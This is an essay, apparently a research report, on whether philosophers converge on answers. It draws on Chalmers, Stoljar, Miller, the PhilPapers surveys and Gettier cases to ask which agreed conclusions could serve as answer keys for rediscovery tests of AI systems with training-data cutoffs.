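Chalmers grants that philosophers have converged on many smaller claims. They are especially likely to agree that a specific theory is false, and they often agree on conditional claims. One of his examples is that conditional probabilities are not probabilities of conditionals. This is the conclusion of Lewis's result, stated without its premises.

Chalmers explains the difference between big and small claims by arguing that philosophers can usually deny a premise without much difficulty. He calls an argument decisive if it uses only premises and inferences that the community treats as practically undeniable. Scientists and mathematicians can get from such premises to surprising conclusions, but philosophers rarely can. When someone refutes a version of utilitarianism, for example, its defenders develop a more sophisticated version that avoids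 the objection. The argument eliminates only a small part of what utilitarians might believe, so an answer key based on it should name the exact version that fails.

Chalmers looked for decisive arguments by asking philosophers online which ones nearly everyone accepts. Most suggestions were arguments against fairly specific views. One was Russell's refutation of a law that Frege had adopted in 1893 as a foundation for arithmetic. The law implied that for any condition there is a collection of exactly the things that meet it. Russell wrote to Frege in 1902 about the collection of all collections that are not members of themselves. This collection would be a member of itself if and only if it were not, which is a contradiction.

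Russell's paradox would be an excellent target for a rediscovery test in most respects. The contradiction is easy to check, its date is clear, and Ernst Zermelo found it independently at about the same time, which suggests that the available materials were sufficient to discover it. In practice, though, the training text would have to include Frege's work in German and stop before 1902. The training data of talkie and TypewriterLM runs well past that date, so it could contain the answer.

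On Chalmers's view, then, counterexamples and conditional results can serve as targets, but most verdicts cannot. Atheism may be an exception, since he thinks philosophers have largely converged on it. But as he says, a theist would regard that convergence as a step backwards, and agreement among philosophers would not by itself show that the theist was wrong.

*Are Philosophers Absurd?* (2026) accepts that the profession has grown without converging on the big questions, but proposes looking for progress in small research communities instead of in philosophy as a whole. On this view, many big questions may in a sense already have answers. Chalmers can partly agree, since he allows that some individuals or groups may have found the truth.

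The proposal works best for technical questions where one group of specialists has done nearly all the work and outsiders have no strong opinions. Physicalists and dualists, however, each have a research community, and they give conflicting answers about the mind. A tester who looks at these smaller groups would still need an independent reason to think one of them is right.

### Stoljar on old problems and their successors

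Stoljar argues in *Is there Progress in Philosophy?* that pessimists overlook solved problems because newer problems on the same topics have replaced them. One of his examples is Descartes's mind-body problem. Descartes held that matter is simply extension in space. He believed we understand extension and thought well enough to see that thought can't be a form of matter. After his death, philosophers and scientists came to believe that matter fills space rather than being identical to it. What fills space was an open question, so Descartes's reason for believing that matter couldn't think no longer held.

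Stoljar sees the same pattern in David Hume's problem of induction. He presents it as a conflict between three claims:

- A reasonable belief about a matter of fact either comes from perception or follows logically from beliefs that do.
- Beliefs about the future do neither.
- Some beliefs about the future are reasonable, such as that I will have dinner tonight.

At least one of these claims must be false. Philosophers now generally reject the first, because evidence can make a conclusion probable without entailing it. Stoljar concludes that Hume's problem, as Hume formulated it, has been solved.

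Stoljar argues that philosophy can make progress even though philosophers still argue about induction and the mind, because every field has successor problems. A historian who discovers what caused the Second World War can go on to ask what caused that cause, and the first answer is still progress. He thinks the topics of philosophy last for centuries while the questions about them change. Continuing debate would show that an old problem is unsolved only if the question were still the same. He thinks today's debate about the mind is about a different question from Descartes's, because it doesn't assume that matter is extension.

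*Is There Progress in Philosophy?*, a critical reply to Stoljar that shares his title, argues that he avoids the historical evidence and that some controversies about the mind have stayed essentially the same since the 17th century. Chalmers's zombie argument gives the critic some support because, like Descartes's argument, it is meant to show that the physical facts leave something about the mind unexplained, although it makes no mention of extension. Hume's problem similarly persists. Even if evidence can support a conclusion without entailing it, a sceptic can still ask why past observations make any particular future more probable. Some Hume scholars also deny that he assumed evidence must entail a conclusion to support it.

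Stoljar has shown that philosophers solved some carefully formulated problems, which is compatible with Chalmers's claim that they haven't converged on the broader ones. The carefully formulated problems are the useful ones for a rediscovery test. A good answer key would require the system to identify the conflicting claims, pick out the faulty one and explain what is wrong with it. Stoljar is also right that it makes no sense to dismiss such solutions as merely negative, because resolving a contradiction requires rejecting at least one of the conflicting claims.

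The solution to Descartes's problem is hard to date because opinion about matter shifted gradually and no single person solved it. More recent examples are easier. In a post on OUPblog, Stoljar writes that philosophers of history around 1960 were asking how one historical event can cause another if causes require strict laws and history has none. Donald Davidson argued in 1963 that a cause and its effect need to fall under a strict law only under some description, which may be very different from the one a historian would use. A tester could put the cutoff just before his paper and ask the system how historical causes are possible.

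### Agreement that surveys miss

Frances thinks philosophers agree much more than surveys suggest. In *Extensive Philosophical Agreement and Progress*, he points to agreement about the reasons for and against theories, about elementary truths involving basic concepts, and about heavily conditional claims. The survey records that dualists and physicalists disagree about the mind, but not that both may see Elisabeth's question as a difficulty for dualism.

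Chalmers could accept nearly all of this, since he grants agreement on smaller questions. Frances adds a reason to think there is a lot of that agreement. But his evidence is weaker than a survey, because he relies on his own sense of what the experts would say. Someone could check his judgment by polling specialists on the exact sentence a tester plans to use as an answer key.

A good target is a claim that philosophers agree on now but had not considered before a known date. Clay and Ontiveros, in *Philosophers Ought to Develop, Theorize About, and Use Philosophically Relevant AI*, cite Frances in connection with the view that progress generally concerns propositions philosophers had not considered before. "This case is a serious objection to that theory" would qualify if philosophers agree on it and nobody had thought of the case before a known date. Everybody also agrees that a justified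 belief can be false, but that would be a poor target because ancient philosophers already knew it.

### Solved problems that leave philosophy

Russell argued in *The Problems of Philosophy* that philosophy seems to have so few definite answers because people stop calling a subject philosophy once they can gain definite knowledge about it. Astronomy and psychology both became separate sciences in this way. If Russell is right, pessimists are judging philosophy only by the questions that nobody has learned to answer yet.

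Chalmers thinks Russell's explanation accounts for some of the gap between philosophy and science, but not all of it. Physics separated from philosophy long ago, so philosophers get no credit for it if we measure progress from 1809 or 1909. Several fields have separated since then, but their biggest questions sometimes remained in philosophy. For example, psychologists have learned a great deal about the mind without settling how it is related to the body. Russell's explanation also leaves out why people found methods for answering some questions and not others. Unless this was luck, something about the remaining questions makes them harder.

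Williamson (2005) suggests that disciplines' departures from philosophy have as much to do with tolerance for dissent as with solutions. A philosopher can challenge an assumption behind any solution and still count as doing philosophy, but people in newer disciplines, such as logic and formal semantics (the mathematical study of meaning), tolerate less of this. Williamson expects such disciplines to keep forming as philosophers bring more questions under theoretical control. If he is right, some of the agreement in these fields may exist because their members have stopped questioning certain assumptions. A tester should therefore check that a proof or other independent evidence supports the agreement.

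Including the fields that have split off from philosophy would add some of the best targets. In 1936 Alan Turing asked what a person can compute by following fixed rules with pencil and paper. He broke the activity into very simple steps and described an abstract machine that could perform them. Nobody can prove that this captures the ordinary idea of computing, because the ordinary idea has no precise definition. But logicians proved that the same functions are computable under Turing's account as under several others that looked different, and nearly everyone accepts his account. His paper is a plausible philosophical target, even though computer scientists now teach it, because he had to work out what following rules consists of before he could prove anything about it. The paper also appeared safely after talkie's cutoff.

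A tester who relied mainly on such cases would be sampling the areas where people found unusually good methods. If Chalmers is right that the remaining questions are harder in some distinctive way, a system that did well on questions about computation might still do badly on questions about free will.

### Progress as understanding

Other philosophers think it is a mistake to judge progress by agreement. Finnur Dellsén, Insa Lawler and James Norton hold that philosophers make progress when they put people in a position to understand more, which means having a better picture of how things depend on one another. People don't all have to accept the same picture. Van Inwagen's argument about free will, for instance, can help a person who rejects his conclusion, because she learns which premise she has to deny and what else she must then believe.

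Chalmers agrees that this is a kind of progress, but he regards giving up the search for answers as "a lowering of our sights". He suspects that most philosophers are mainly trying to find out the truth. The 2020 PhilPapers survey gives this only limited support. Asked for the most important aim of philosophy, 55.8% of respondents chose understanding and 42.2% chose truth or knowledge. Respondents could choose more than one aim, but understanding also came first among those who chose only one (29.6% of all respondents, against 17.7%). The two aims overlap, since many philosophers would say that you can't understand free will if your beliefs about it are false.

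This overlap is a problem for the understanding view. If understanding requires an accurate picture of what depends on what, a physicalist and a dualist will disagree about whether a new theory of consciousness has improved anyone's understanding. Not requiring agreement makes progress easier to achieve without making it easier to recognise.

Lewis Ross's definition of progress, which Clay and Ontiveros adopt, has a similar problem. It counts an increase in true beliefs across the field as progress, along with steps towards them, such as detecting errors and asking worthwhile questions. That seems sensible, but if we don't know the answer, it can be hard to tell whether a new question has brought us closer to it.

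These views appeal to a tester because they permit targets with no agreed answer, including problems, distinctions and new ways of organising a debate. *Making Philosophical Progress* would add what it calls "philosophical devices", which increase our ability to think about the world. But the grader can't then compare the output with an accepted conclusion. The grader could instead ask philosophers from opposing sides whether the system has identified something their own view needs to explain, or test whether people new to the dispute can state each side's commitments more accurately after reading the output. Both methods are slow and expensive, and a well-written summary of familiar positions might score highly on the second.

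## How much agreement a target needs

A tester has to decide how widely philosophers must accept a conclusion before comparing an AI's output with it. The 2020 PhilPapers Survey, which the previous section used for opinions about progress, is the main source of figures on what philosophers accept. Its percentages need careful reading because they depend on whom the organisers asked and how they counted the answers.

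### What the PhilPapers Survey measures

PhilPapers, an online index of philosophical research, ran the survey in October and November 2020. It invited 7,685 philosophers, and 1,785 (23%) completed the survey. In Australia, Britain, Canada, Ireland, New Zealand and the United States, it invited the regular staff of philosophy departments with at least four members. Elsewhere it invited only people who had published in English. Most respondents (1,430) were analytic philosophers, and 1,004 worked in the United States.

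The survey had 100 questions. Each respondent received 40 main questions and ten chosen at random from the other 60, and could then answer the rest. Respondents could accept an answer or lean towards it, and PhilPapers adds the two together. It reports an inclusive count of everyone who endorsed an answer, and an exclusive count that leaves out people who also endorsed another answer. Virtue ethics gets 37.0% on the inclusive count and 25.0% on the exclusive count, because many of its supporters combine it with a rival theory.

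People who didn't want to choose could instead say, for example, that they were agnostic, that the question was too unclear, or that there was no fact of the matter. The PhilPapers percentages include these responses but exclude people who skipped a question or said they were not familiar enough with it. For the question of whether the continuum hypothesis (a claim about the sizes of infinite sets) is definitely true or false, these exclusions removed 632 people and left 478.

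Such choices can determine whether a view has a majority. Of the people who answered the question about true contradictions, 71.4% said such contradictions are impossible. Among everyone who saw the question, including those who skipped it, the figure was 58.5%. It fell to 44.8% when the organisers also corrected for who had taken part and who had volunteered for extra questions. Most corrections were much smaller, but a tester who relied on the first figure would have missed this one.

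The order of the questions can also affect the answers. Respondents were asked whether to divert a runaway trolley from a track where it will kill five people onto one where it will kill one, and whether to save the five by pushing a man off a footbridge. Among those who took a side on diverting the trolley, 89.2% would divert it when the questions came in one order and 77.5% when they came in the other. The organisers checked every pair of questions and found that an effect this strong was unusual.

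### Where agreement is highest

These are the answers with the most support in the survey, apart from those that reject a claim:

| Answer | Accept or lean towards | People answering |
|---|---|---|
| Some adult humans are conscious | 95.1% | 1,092 |
| Some cats are conscious | 88.6% | 1,092 |
| Some newborn babies are conscious | 84.3% | 1,092 |
| Abortion in the first three months is permissible | 81.7% | 1,122 |
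| Non-sceptical realism about the external world | 79.5% | 1,764 |
| I would not enter the experience machine | 76.9% | 1,642 |
| Capital punishment is impermissible | 75.1% | 1,122 |

Nobody had to discover that adult humans are conscious. Nearly everyone also believes, before studying philosophy, that there is a world outside our minds and that we can know about it, a view called non-sceptical realism. A system could give both of these answers after reading almost anything. Abortion and capital punishment are more controversial, but both sides of those debates were in print long ago, so a system could just repeat the side that philosophers later favoured.

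The experience machine is closer to a usable target. Robert Nozick described it in 1974 as a device that would give people any experiences they liked while they floated in a tank. Most people say they wouldn't plug in, which suggests that they care about more than how their lives feel. Nozick's achievement was thinking of the case, since the verdict comes easily once the case is described. An answer key should therefore require a case of this kind and an explanation of which theory it threatens, and give no credit for just answering "no" to a question about the machine.

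The organisers chose questions that suited a multiple-choice format and that at least half of the people they invited would recognise. This favours famous disputes between theories, so the table doesn't show that philosophers agree only on the obvious. The organisers didn't ask whether Lewis's assumptions about conditionals conflict, or whether Russell refuted Frege's law. A tester who wants to know how many philosophers accept a particular key would have to poll them on it.

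### Vickers's 95% test

Vickers (2022), in *What is future-proof science?*, proposes a threshold for science that could help a tester interpret such a poll. He wants to identify claims that will last as long as science does, and he thinks the best way is to ignore the evidence for a claim and look only at what scientists think of it. A claim passes his test if at least 95% of the relevant scientists would call it a scientific fact and their community is large, international and diverse. Vickers says nobody has ever overturned a claim that met these criteria.

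This is stricter than the standard in the PhilPapers Survey, which counted leaning towards an answer as support for it. Only two of the 1,092 respondents rejected the claim that some adult humans are conscious, yet acceptance barely reached 95% because others did not commit themselves. It drops to 89.3% if we include the people who skipped the question. A threshold that even this claim might fail would exclude almost every verdict in philosophy. It could also exclude good keys merely because some people have never read the proof and so can't be expected to endorse it.

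The 95% figure also depends on a historical record that philosophy lacks. Vickers can point to scientific claims that met this threshold and then survived many opportunities for refutation. The first PhilPapers Survey was in 2009, and even if older figures existed, survival would be weaker evidence in philosophy. New measurements can force scientists to give up a claim they would rather keep, whereas a philosophical claim might survive because philosophers lost interest in questioning it.

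Vickers reasonably looks at opinion instead of evidence, because the evidence for a theory such as evolution is too extensive and spread across too many disciplines for one person to assess it all. But philosophical arguments are usually short enough for a grader to read, and anyone who can follow Lewis's proof learns more by checking it than by counting the people who accept it.

According to the news site Coda Story, Vickers asked academics about the colour of grass in an early survey trial. Some replied that colour is an objective property of grass, and others that only light exists physically and green is something people perceive. The data were almost worthless as a measure of agreement. The respondents presumably agreed about how grass looks, but the wording left room for them to disagree about what colour is. A tester's poll would need to avoid such disputes by asking about the exact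 wording of the key.

### Miller's conditions

Miller, in *When is consensus knowledge based?*, thinks we need to know why people agree as well as how many do. He argues that even if we have no other way to check a claim, we can infer that it is true from a community's agreement if knowledge is the best explanation of that agreement. The community might instead have been lucky, like someone who reads the right time from a stopped clock, or something might have misled all its members. They might also have agreed for reasons unrelated to the truth. Miller's example is a 1956 report in which leading American geneticists concealed their disagreements about safe doses of radiation, partly because they feared that physicists would claim the subject.

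A large consensus can be wrong even when its members have different motives. For about 30 years from the mid-1950s, medical scientists agreed that excess acid caused stomach ulcers. An influential 1954 paper seemed to refute the rival theory that bacteria did. Physiologists thought the stomach was too acidic for bacteria, and drug companies had little reason to promote a theory on which a single course of antibiotics would replace years of antacids. In 1984 Barry Marshall infected himself with the bacteria to challenge the consensus, and he later shared a Nobel Prize for the work. If Vickers is right about the historical record, the acid theory must have failed his test in some way, but it is hard to say how without a poll from the 1970s.

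Miller sets out three conditions that make knowledge the best explanation, and a consensus can meet each of them to a greater or lesser degree:

- Social calibration: the members share standards of evidence, any formal methods and a basic picture of what they are studying.
- Apparent consilience: varied lines of evidence all seem to support the claim.
- Social diversity: the members differ enough that a shared interest or prejudice is unlikely to explain their agreement.

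A survey majority does not automatically meet the first condition. Miller uses Steve Fuller's distinction between an essential consensus, which a group reaches through shared standards, and an accidental one, in which people hold the same belief for separate reasons. Agreement in a poll is the standard example of an accidental consensus, because pollsters don't check that everyone understands the question in the same way. Two thirds of the PhilPapers respondents are atheists, for instance, but one may have been persuaded by the existence of suffering and another may never have taken religion seriously.

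An answer key can be limited to what rival views share. The key for Lewis's result, for example, left open which assumption is false. The same approach works for quantum mechanics. Physicists disagree about what the theory implies about reality, and philosophers are just as divided. In the survey, none of the four interpretations offered had more than 22% support. But physicists all use the same mathematics, so Miller limits their consensus to the mathematics and its predictions.

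A key may even need to list rules of proof among its premises. Miller notes that some mathematicians, called intuitionists, reject existence proofs that don't show how to construct the thing, so mathematicians as a whole have no consensus on results that depend on such proofs. In the survey, 26.4% of respondents favoured some non-classical logic. Those respondents could still accept a key that listed the disputed principles of logic this way.

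Apparent consilience is harder to achieve in philosophy. Philosophers often accept a verdict about a thought experiment because it seems obvious, and many of them first read the case and the verdict together in the same article or textbook. A thousand such judgements may therefore provide little more evidence than one. Miller discusses a similar example from Alvin Goldman, in which a guru's followers believe whatever he tells them, so their agreement adds no evidence beyond his word. Agreement on Turing's account of computation is much stronger evidence, because logicians who started from different ideas arrived at equivalent accounts.

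To show why diversity matters, Miller imagines several kinds of study agreeing that secondhand smoke is harmless, until we learn that tobacco companies supported all of them. Philosophers rarely have a financial stake in their conclusions, and they have a professional incentive to disagree, since it is hard to build a career by defending what everyone already thinks. Near-unanimity among them is therefore more impressive than it would be in a field that punished dissent. Still, they may share a background that affects their judgement. About four fifths of the survey's respondents were men, and most had similar philosophical training.

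Miller's conditions carry over to philosophy better than Vickers's percentage does, because a tester can use them to decide what to investigate when the only evidence is opinion. But to apply them, the tester has to find out why philosophers accept a claim, and multiple-choice surveys don't record those reasons.

### Specialists and selection

Polling only specialists could skew a tester's measure of agreement, even though they know the arguments best, because people's views may affect which subject they choose. The philosophy of religion is the clearest case. Among those who took a side in the 2020 survey, 77.8% of philosophers of religion were theists, compared with 17.0% of other philosophers.

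The arguments might have convinced the specialists, or people who already believed in God might have been more likely to enter the field. The survey doesn't show how much each contributed. Theists made up about 22% of all respondents who took a side. If studying the philosophy of religion never changed anyone's mind, theists would have to be about twelve times as likely as atheists to specialise in it to explain the result. That difference is large, but not incredible for a subject that matters so much to believers.

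Selection can also make one point of agreement look like two. Many physicists say that life could not have existed if certain physical constants had been slightly different. Asked what explains this apparent fine-tuning, 73.7% of the philosophers of religion who took a side chose design, against 12.5% of other philosophers. But belief in God and belief in design were strongly correlated across the survey (0.72, where 1 is a perfect correlation), so whatever drew theists into the field would also have drawn in believers in design.

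Specialists sometimes agree less than other philosophers do. Contextualists about knowledge think that whether it is true to say "she knows the bank is open" depends partly on the speaker's situation, such as how much it matters to be right. Among philosophers who took a side, 71.3% of those outside epistemology (the study of knowledge) accepted contextualism, compared with 49.8% of epistemologists. A tester who polled the whole profession would have found considerable agreement, even though epistemologists were split.

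What specialists concede against their own side may be a more useful guide. In 1955 the philosopher J. L. Mackie, an atheist, argued that the existence of evil contradicts that of an all-powerful and wholly good God. Alvin Plantinga, a Christian, replied in the 1970s that even an all-powerful God might be unable to create free people who never do wrong. William Rowe, also an atheist, wrote in 1979 that nobody had shown a contradiction. He added that if free will is incompatible with determinism, there is a fairly compelling argument that God's existence is consistent with evil. The large number of theists in the field can't explain Rowe's concession. A key based on it would record that Mackie's premises do not establish a contradiction, and would leave open whether God exists.

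### The cost of a doubtful answer key

A test with an unreliable key can hide real differences between systems. The calculation below is an invented illustration, and its numbers don't come from any experiment. Suppose each question has two possible answers. A system gives the true answer with probability a, and the key contains the true answer with probability q. The system matches the key when both are right or both are wrong, so its expected score is

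qa + (1 − q)(1 − a).

If one system has ability a₁ and another has ability a₂, the expected gap between their scores is

(2q − 1)(a₁ − a₂).

The expected gap between two systems' scores shrinks from their full difference in ability when the answer key is perfect to zero when the key is chosen by tossing a coin. The table compares a system that is right 90% of the time with one that is right 60% of the time. The last column gives roughly how many questions both would have to answer for the expected gap to be twice its standard error, a common rule of thumb for telling a real difference from chance.

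| Chance the key is right (q) | Better system's score | Weaker system's score | Gap | Questions needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 60% | 30 points | 15 |
| 0.95 | 86% | 59% | 27 points | 20 |
| 0.75 | 70% | 55% | 15 points | 70 |
| 0.556 | 54% | 51% | 3 points | 1,500 |

The value in the bottom row is the share of two-boxers among survey respondents who took a side on Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about rational choice. To separate two systems of very different ability, a test would need about 1,500 questions as evenly divided as that one, far more than even Chalmers's list of decisive arguments could supply.

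Treating a vote share as the probability that an answer is true would be a mistake, though, because polling a different group can change the share without changing whether the answer is true. Suppose a tester puts "God exists" in the answer key. The better system should lead by about 17 points if q is set by the vote of philosophers of religion, but trail by about 20 if q is set by the vote of other philosophers.

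The formula also gives an average over many questions. The key for a single target is either right or wrong, and if it is wrong, the better system would score on average 30 points lower than the weaker one over repeated runs. More questions would help only if the mistakes in the key were independent, and they probably wouldn't be. In the survey, physicalism about the mind correlated at 0.62 with naturalism about philosophical method, roughly the view that philosophy should work the way science does. If most philosophers are wrong about one of these, they may well be wrong about the other.

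Most rediscovery targets have more than two possible answers. If a system has to write an argument, there are many ways to be wrong, and a wrong output is unlikely to match a wrong key by accident. The gap then shrinks less, by a factor closer to q than to 2q − 1. But the system might share the philosophers' mistakes because it learned from the same books, and it would then get credit for repeating them when the key is wrong.

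### Quine's attack and how long agreement lasts

Some answer keys seem safe when a tester writes them but doubtful later. In 1951 Quine attacked the distinction between analytic and synthetic truths. Analytic truths, such as "all bachelors are unmarried", are true because of what the words mean, while synthetic truths also depend on what the world is like. Quine argued that the usual definitions of "analytic" rely on other notions, such as sameness of meaning, that need explaining just as much. His article became one of the most famous in 20th-century philosophy.

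A tester in the 1970s might reasonably have written "there is no analytic-synthetic distinction" in an answer key. In the 2020 survey, 62.5% of respondents accepted or leaned towards the distinction, and 25.8% rejected or leaned against it. This doesn't prove that opinion reversed, since there is no matching survey from the 1970s. Some who answered "yes" may also have had in mind a more modest distinction than the one Quine attacked. Even so, a tester using that key today would mark most of the profession wrong.

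A narrower key would have lasted better, such as the claim that the definitions Quine examined all rely on notions that need the same kind of explanation as "analytic". H. P. Grice and P. F. Strawson, who defended the analytic-synthetic distinction in 1956, could have accepted this claim, because they replied that a distinction can be real even if nobody can define it in independent terms.

The two PhilPapers surveys allow a more precise comparison over a shorter period. PhilPapers compares similar departments in 2009 and 2020, using exclusive counts because the earlier survey gave people fewer ways to combine answers. It measures change by swing, which is the change in an answer's relative strength. Relative strength is the answer's percentage minus the average percentage for all answers to that question. On the analytic-synthetic distinction, "yes" fell from 64.9% to 63.7% and "no" fell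 from 27.1% to 20.7%. The relative strength of "yes" therefore rose from 18.9 to 21.5, a swing of 2.6 points in its favour, even though its percentage fell.

Few swings were much bigger. The largest was 7.5 points, away from invariantism, the main rival of contextualism about knowledge. The next largest was 6.7 points, towards non-classical logic. Among people who answered both surveys, most swings were under two points.

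That stability is weak evidence that anything is settled. Support for physicalism about the mind went from 56.5% to 57.4% in the comparable departments, and philosophers were still arguing about it. Eleven years is a small part of a career, and the figures suggest that philosophers rarely change their minds once they have taken a position. Support that lasted after a new generation had replaced a claim's first advocates would be better evidence, but two surveys so close together can't show that.

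### Matching the threshold to the key

No single percentage would suit every target, because some answer keys require philosophers to accept more than others do. For a verdict, even 95% support wouldn't be enough on its own. The tester would also need some reason, of the kind Miller describes, to think that the agreement came from knowledge. Most of the verdicts in the PhilPapers Survey don't come close to 95%, so the question of where the agreement came from seldom arises.

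A key that states a problem or a distinction needs support from people on opposite sides, such as dualists and physicalists for Elisabeth's question. Reporting only a total of 90% support could mislead, because the other 10% might be all the people whose theory the key threatens. The tester should report each side's support separately.

The people to ask about a counterexample are specialists who know the theory well, including any who still defend it. The survey is little help here because, although nearly a quarter of those who answered its question on the analysis of knowledge still chose justified true belief, it had no question about Gettier's cases. If 59 specialists chosen at random all agreed, the tester could be 95% confident that at least 95% of the whole group would. With even one dissenter, the sample would have to be larger for the same confidence. Some specialisms have barely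 59 people, and many of them would not reply.

For a proof, competent checking matters much more than the number of people who agree. The second volume of Frege's work on the foundations of arithmetic was already being printed when he read Russell's letter in 1902. He wrote back within days, accepting that his law led to a contradiction. He had more reason than anyone to find a mistake in Russell's reasoning, so his agreement was better evidence than a large poll would have been. A few specialists with different views could also compare the formal premises with the English wording of the key.

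## Gettier cases

Frege could see that Russell was right by following a proof. The most famous counterexample in modern philosophy also depends on a judgement about a case. Gettier's *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?* (1963), an article of three pages, attacked the view that a person S knows a proposition P if and only if

1. P is true,
2. S believes P, and
3. S is justified in believing P.

Each condition seems reasonable. Nobody can know something false, or know something without believing it, and a lucky guess isn't knowledge even when it's right. Gettier asked whether the three conditions together are enough. He found versions of the definition in recent books by A. J. Ayer (1956) and Roderick Chisholm (1957), and suggested more tentatively that Plato had considered one like it.

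### Smith, Jones and Barcelona

In one of Gettier's two stories, Smith has strong evidence that Jones owns a Ford. Jones has had one for as long as Smith can remember, and has just offered him a lift in one. Smith has no idea where his other friend, Brown, is. He picks Barcelona at random and infers from his belief about Jones that either Jones owns a Ford or Brown is in Barcelona. But Jones doesn't currently own a Ford and is driving a rented car. By coincidence, Brown is in Barcelona.

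Smith's conclusion is true because of where Brown is. Smith believes it because he inferred it from another of his beliefs, and he is justified because he reasoned correctly and had strong evidence for that other belief. Yet Gettier says that Smith doesn't know it, and most philosophers who read the article agreed that such cases were a serious problem for the definition.

Gettier states two assumptions before he presents his cases. The first is that a person can be justified in believing something false, in the sense of "justified" that matters for knowledge. The second is that if someone is justified in believing P, correctly deduces Q from P and accepts Q as a result, she is justified in believing Q.

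With these assumptions, the Barcelona story gives a general method for constructing Gettier cases. Let P be any false belief for which a person has good evidence, and Q any truth about which she has no evidence.

1. She is justified in believing P.
2. She deduces "P or Q" from P, and believes it for that reason.
3. By the second assumption, she is justified in believing "P or Q".
4. "P or Q" is true, because Q is true.
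5. She therefore has a justified true belief, but her evidence has nothing to do with what makes it true.
6. She does not know that P or Q.
7. Therefore justified true belief is not enough for knowledge.

The first five steps need only the two assumptions and the description of the case. Step 6 is the judgement. Gettier gives a reason for it in his other story, where Smith has heard that Jones will get a certain job and has counted ten coins in Jones's pocket. Smith concludes that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. In fact Smith will get the job, and he happens to have ten coins in his own pocket. His belief is true because of coins he never counted. That is a good reason to deny that he knows, but not a proof, because the definition Gettier is criticizing doesn't require any connection between a person's evidence and what makes the belief true.

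### Three possible answer keys

A tester could take three different answer keys from this episode. One is that the definition fails. Another is that cases like Smith's show why it fails. A more ambitious key would also name a condition that, added to justified true belief, makes it knowledge.

The repair to the definition of knowledge would be the worst choice for a rediscovery test. Michael Clark proposed one in 1963, soon after Gettier's article appeared: the belief must not rest on any false premise. This deals with Smith, who relied on the false belief that Jones owned a Ford. But suppose a driver passes through a county full of fake barns that look real from the road, and happens to look at the only real one. Her belief that it is a barn doesn't seem to rest on a false premise, yet many philosophers think she is too lucky to know it. Other repairs have met counterexamples too. In *Gettier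 Across Cultures*, Machery, Stich and colleagues (2015) count dozens of proposals and say that none has won wide acceptance.

Even the objections to the repairs are less secure than the original cases. *Knowledge, Justification, and Adequate Reasons* (2014) notes that philosophers' verdicts on the fake-barn case are notoriously less stable than those on Gettier's stories. A key that refers to "Gettier cases" in general could therefore commit the grader to verdicts many epistemologists would not give.

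### What the 23.6% might mean

PhilPapers asked philosophers in 2020 which analysis of knowledge they favoured. Of the 1,025 who answered, 23.6% accepted or leaned towards justified true belief, 32.2% favoured some other analysis, 30.6% thought that knowledge has no analysis, and 14.8% gave a different response, such as being undecided. About 62% endorsed only one of the two answers on which knowledge is not justified true belief, which is surprisingly low given how often philosophers present Gettier cases as a refutation of that definition.

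Some of the 23.6% may use "justified" in a stricter sense than Gettier did. They might count a belief as justified only if the person's evidence guarantees its truth, or only if it doesn't depend on a falsehood. Smith's belief would then fail the third condition, so the definition would imply that he doesn't know. These philosophers would agree with Gettier about Smith but reject one of Gettier's assumptions.

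Others may think Smith does know. *Learning Ex Nihilo* (2019), a paper on automated reasoning, allows that people like Smith have knowledge but grades knowledge on a five-point scale from "more likely than not" to "certain". Still others may regard the definition as close enough for most purposes.

Philosophers who use "justified" strictly could endorse a key that stated Gettier's assumptions explicitly, while those who think Smith knows would still object to step 6. The PhilPapers survey included no question about Smith or the meaning of "justified", so its figures don't show how many respondents hold each view. A poll for a rediscovery test would have to include both questions.

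### Weatherson's defence of the definition

In *What Good Are Counterexamples?* (2003), Brian Weatherson argued that philosophers give up theories too quickly when a case seems to go against them. In ethics, people sometimes keep an attractive theory and conclude that their reaction to an odd case was mistaken. He thinks epistemologists should at least consider doing the same with the theory that knowledge is justified true belief.

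His argument assumes that a word's meaning depends partly on how people use it and partly on whether there is a natural or important category close to that use. On this view, people who called whales fish were wrong because the important biological category nearby excludes whales. Justified true belief is a simple category that fits most of what people say about knowledge, while definitions that also fit Gettier's cases tend to be long and look contrived. So "knows" might mean justified true belief, in which case Smith does know and almost everyone has misjudged his case.

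One reply is that people had reason to reclassify whales only after biologists made discoveries about them, and nobody has made similar discoveries about justified true belief. Justified true belief may also not be a simple category. Philosophers disagree about what justifies a belief as well as about what knowledge is, so the definition may look simple only because it leaves "justified" unexplained. Timothy Williamson instead treats knowledge as the basic notion and uses it to explain justification.

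The exceptions are also easy to produce. A theory can survive a few strange cases, but the recipe above generates one from any well-supported false belief. The distinction people draw in these cases seems useful, because Smith would lose his only reason for his true belief as soon as he learned about the rented car, while someone who had just seen Brown in Barcelona would still have theirs.

These replies make Weatherson's possibility unlikely but don't rule it out, because they rest on how natural or useful a category is, and philosophers weigh those things differently. The verdict that the definition fails is therefore well supported but not proved. Weatherson could still accept every step of the recipe up to the fifth.

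### Whether people outside philosophy agree

Experiments on people who have never studied philosophy can help to check whether agreement on step 6 is only a product of philosophers' training.

In *Normativity and Epistemic Intuitions*, Weinberg, Nichols and Stich (2001) reported evidence that the verdict varies between cultures. They gave Rutgers undergraduates a story about Bob, who thinks his friend Jill has an American car because she has had a Buick for years. He doesn't know that the Buick has been stolen, or that Jill has replaced it with a Pontiac, which is also American. The students had to say whether Bob really knows that Jill's car is American or only believes it. Most of those with Western backgrounds said he only believes it, compared with 43% of the East Asian students and 39% of the South Asian students.

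If this difference were real, it would be hard to explain why a grader should follow the Western students. But each Asian group had only 23 members, so the percentages correspond to ten and nine people. If two more East Asian students had given the Western answer, it would have been the majority answer in their group.

Later researchers could not reproduce the difference. Kim and Yuan, in *No Cross-Cultural Differences in Gettier Car Case Intuition*, used the same story about Bob and found no evidence of a difference, and two other groups also failed to find one. Some of the follow-up studies were small too. Jennifer Nagel and colleagues had 24 East Asian participants. John Turri presented one of the 2001 stories in stages to 27 people in India, and 85% of them denied that its protagonist had knowledge.

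Stich, a co-author of the 2001 paper, later joined Edouard Machery and others in a 2015 study that tested 521 people in Brazil, India, Japan and the United States in their own languages. In one story, Paul's wife, Mary Jones, hasn't come home from work, and a hospital tells him that it has admitted a Mary Jones after a car crash. That patient is somebody else with the same name, but Paul's wife is in another hospital after a heart attack, so he is right that she is in hospital.

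Participants first said whether Paul knew this. Later they chose between saying that he knew it and saying that he felt as if he knew it but didn't actually know it. On the second question, 64.9% to 94.6% denied knowledge, depending on the country and the story, and the countries did not differ significantly. On the first question, only 32.5% to 37.5% of the Indian participants, who answered in Bengali, denied it. Machery and colleagues suspect this is because the usual Bengali word for "know" can also cover belief.

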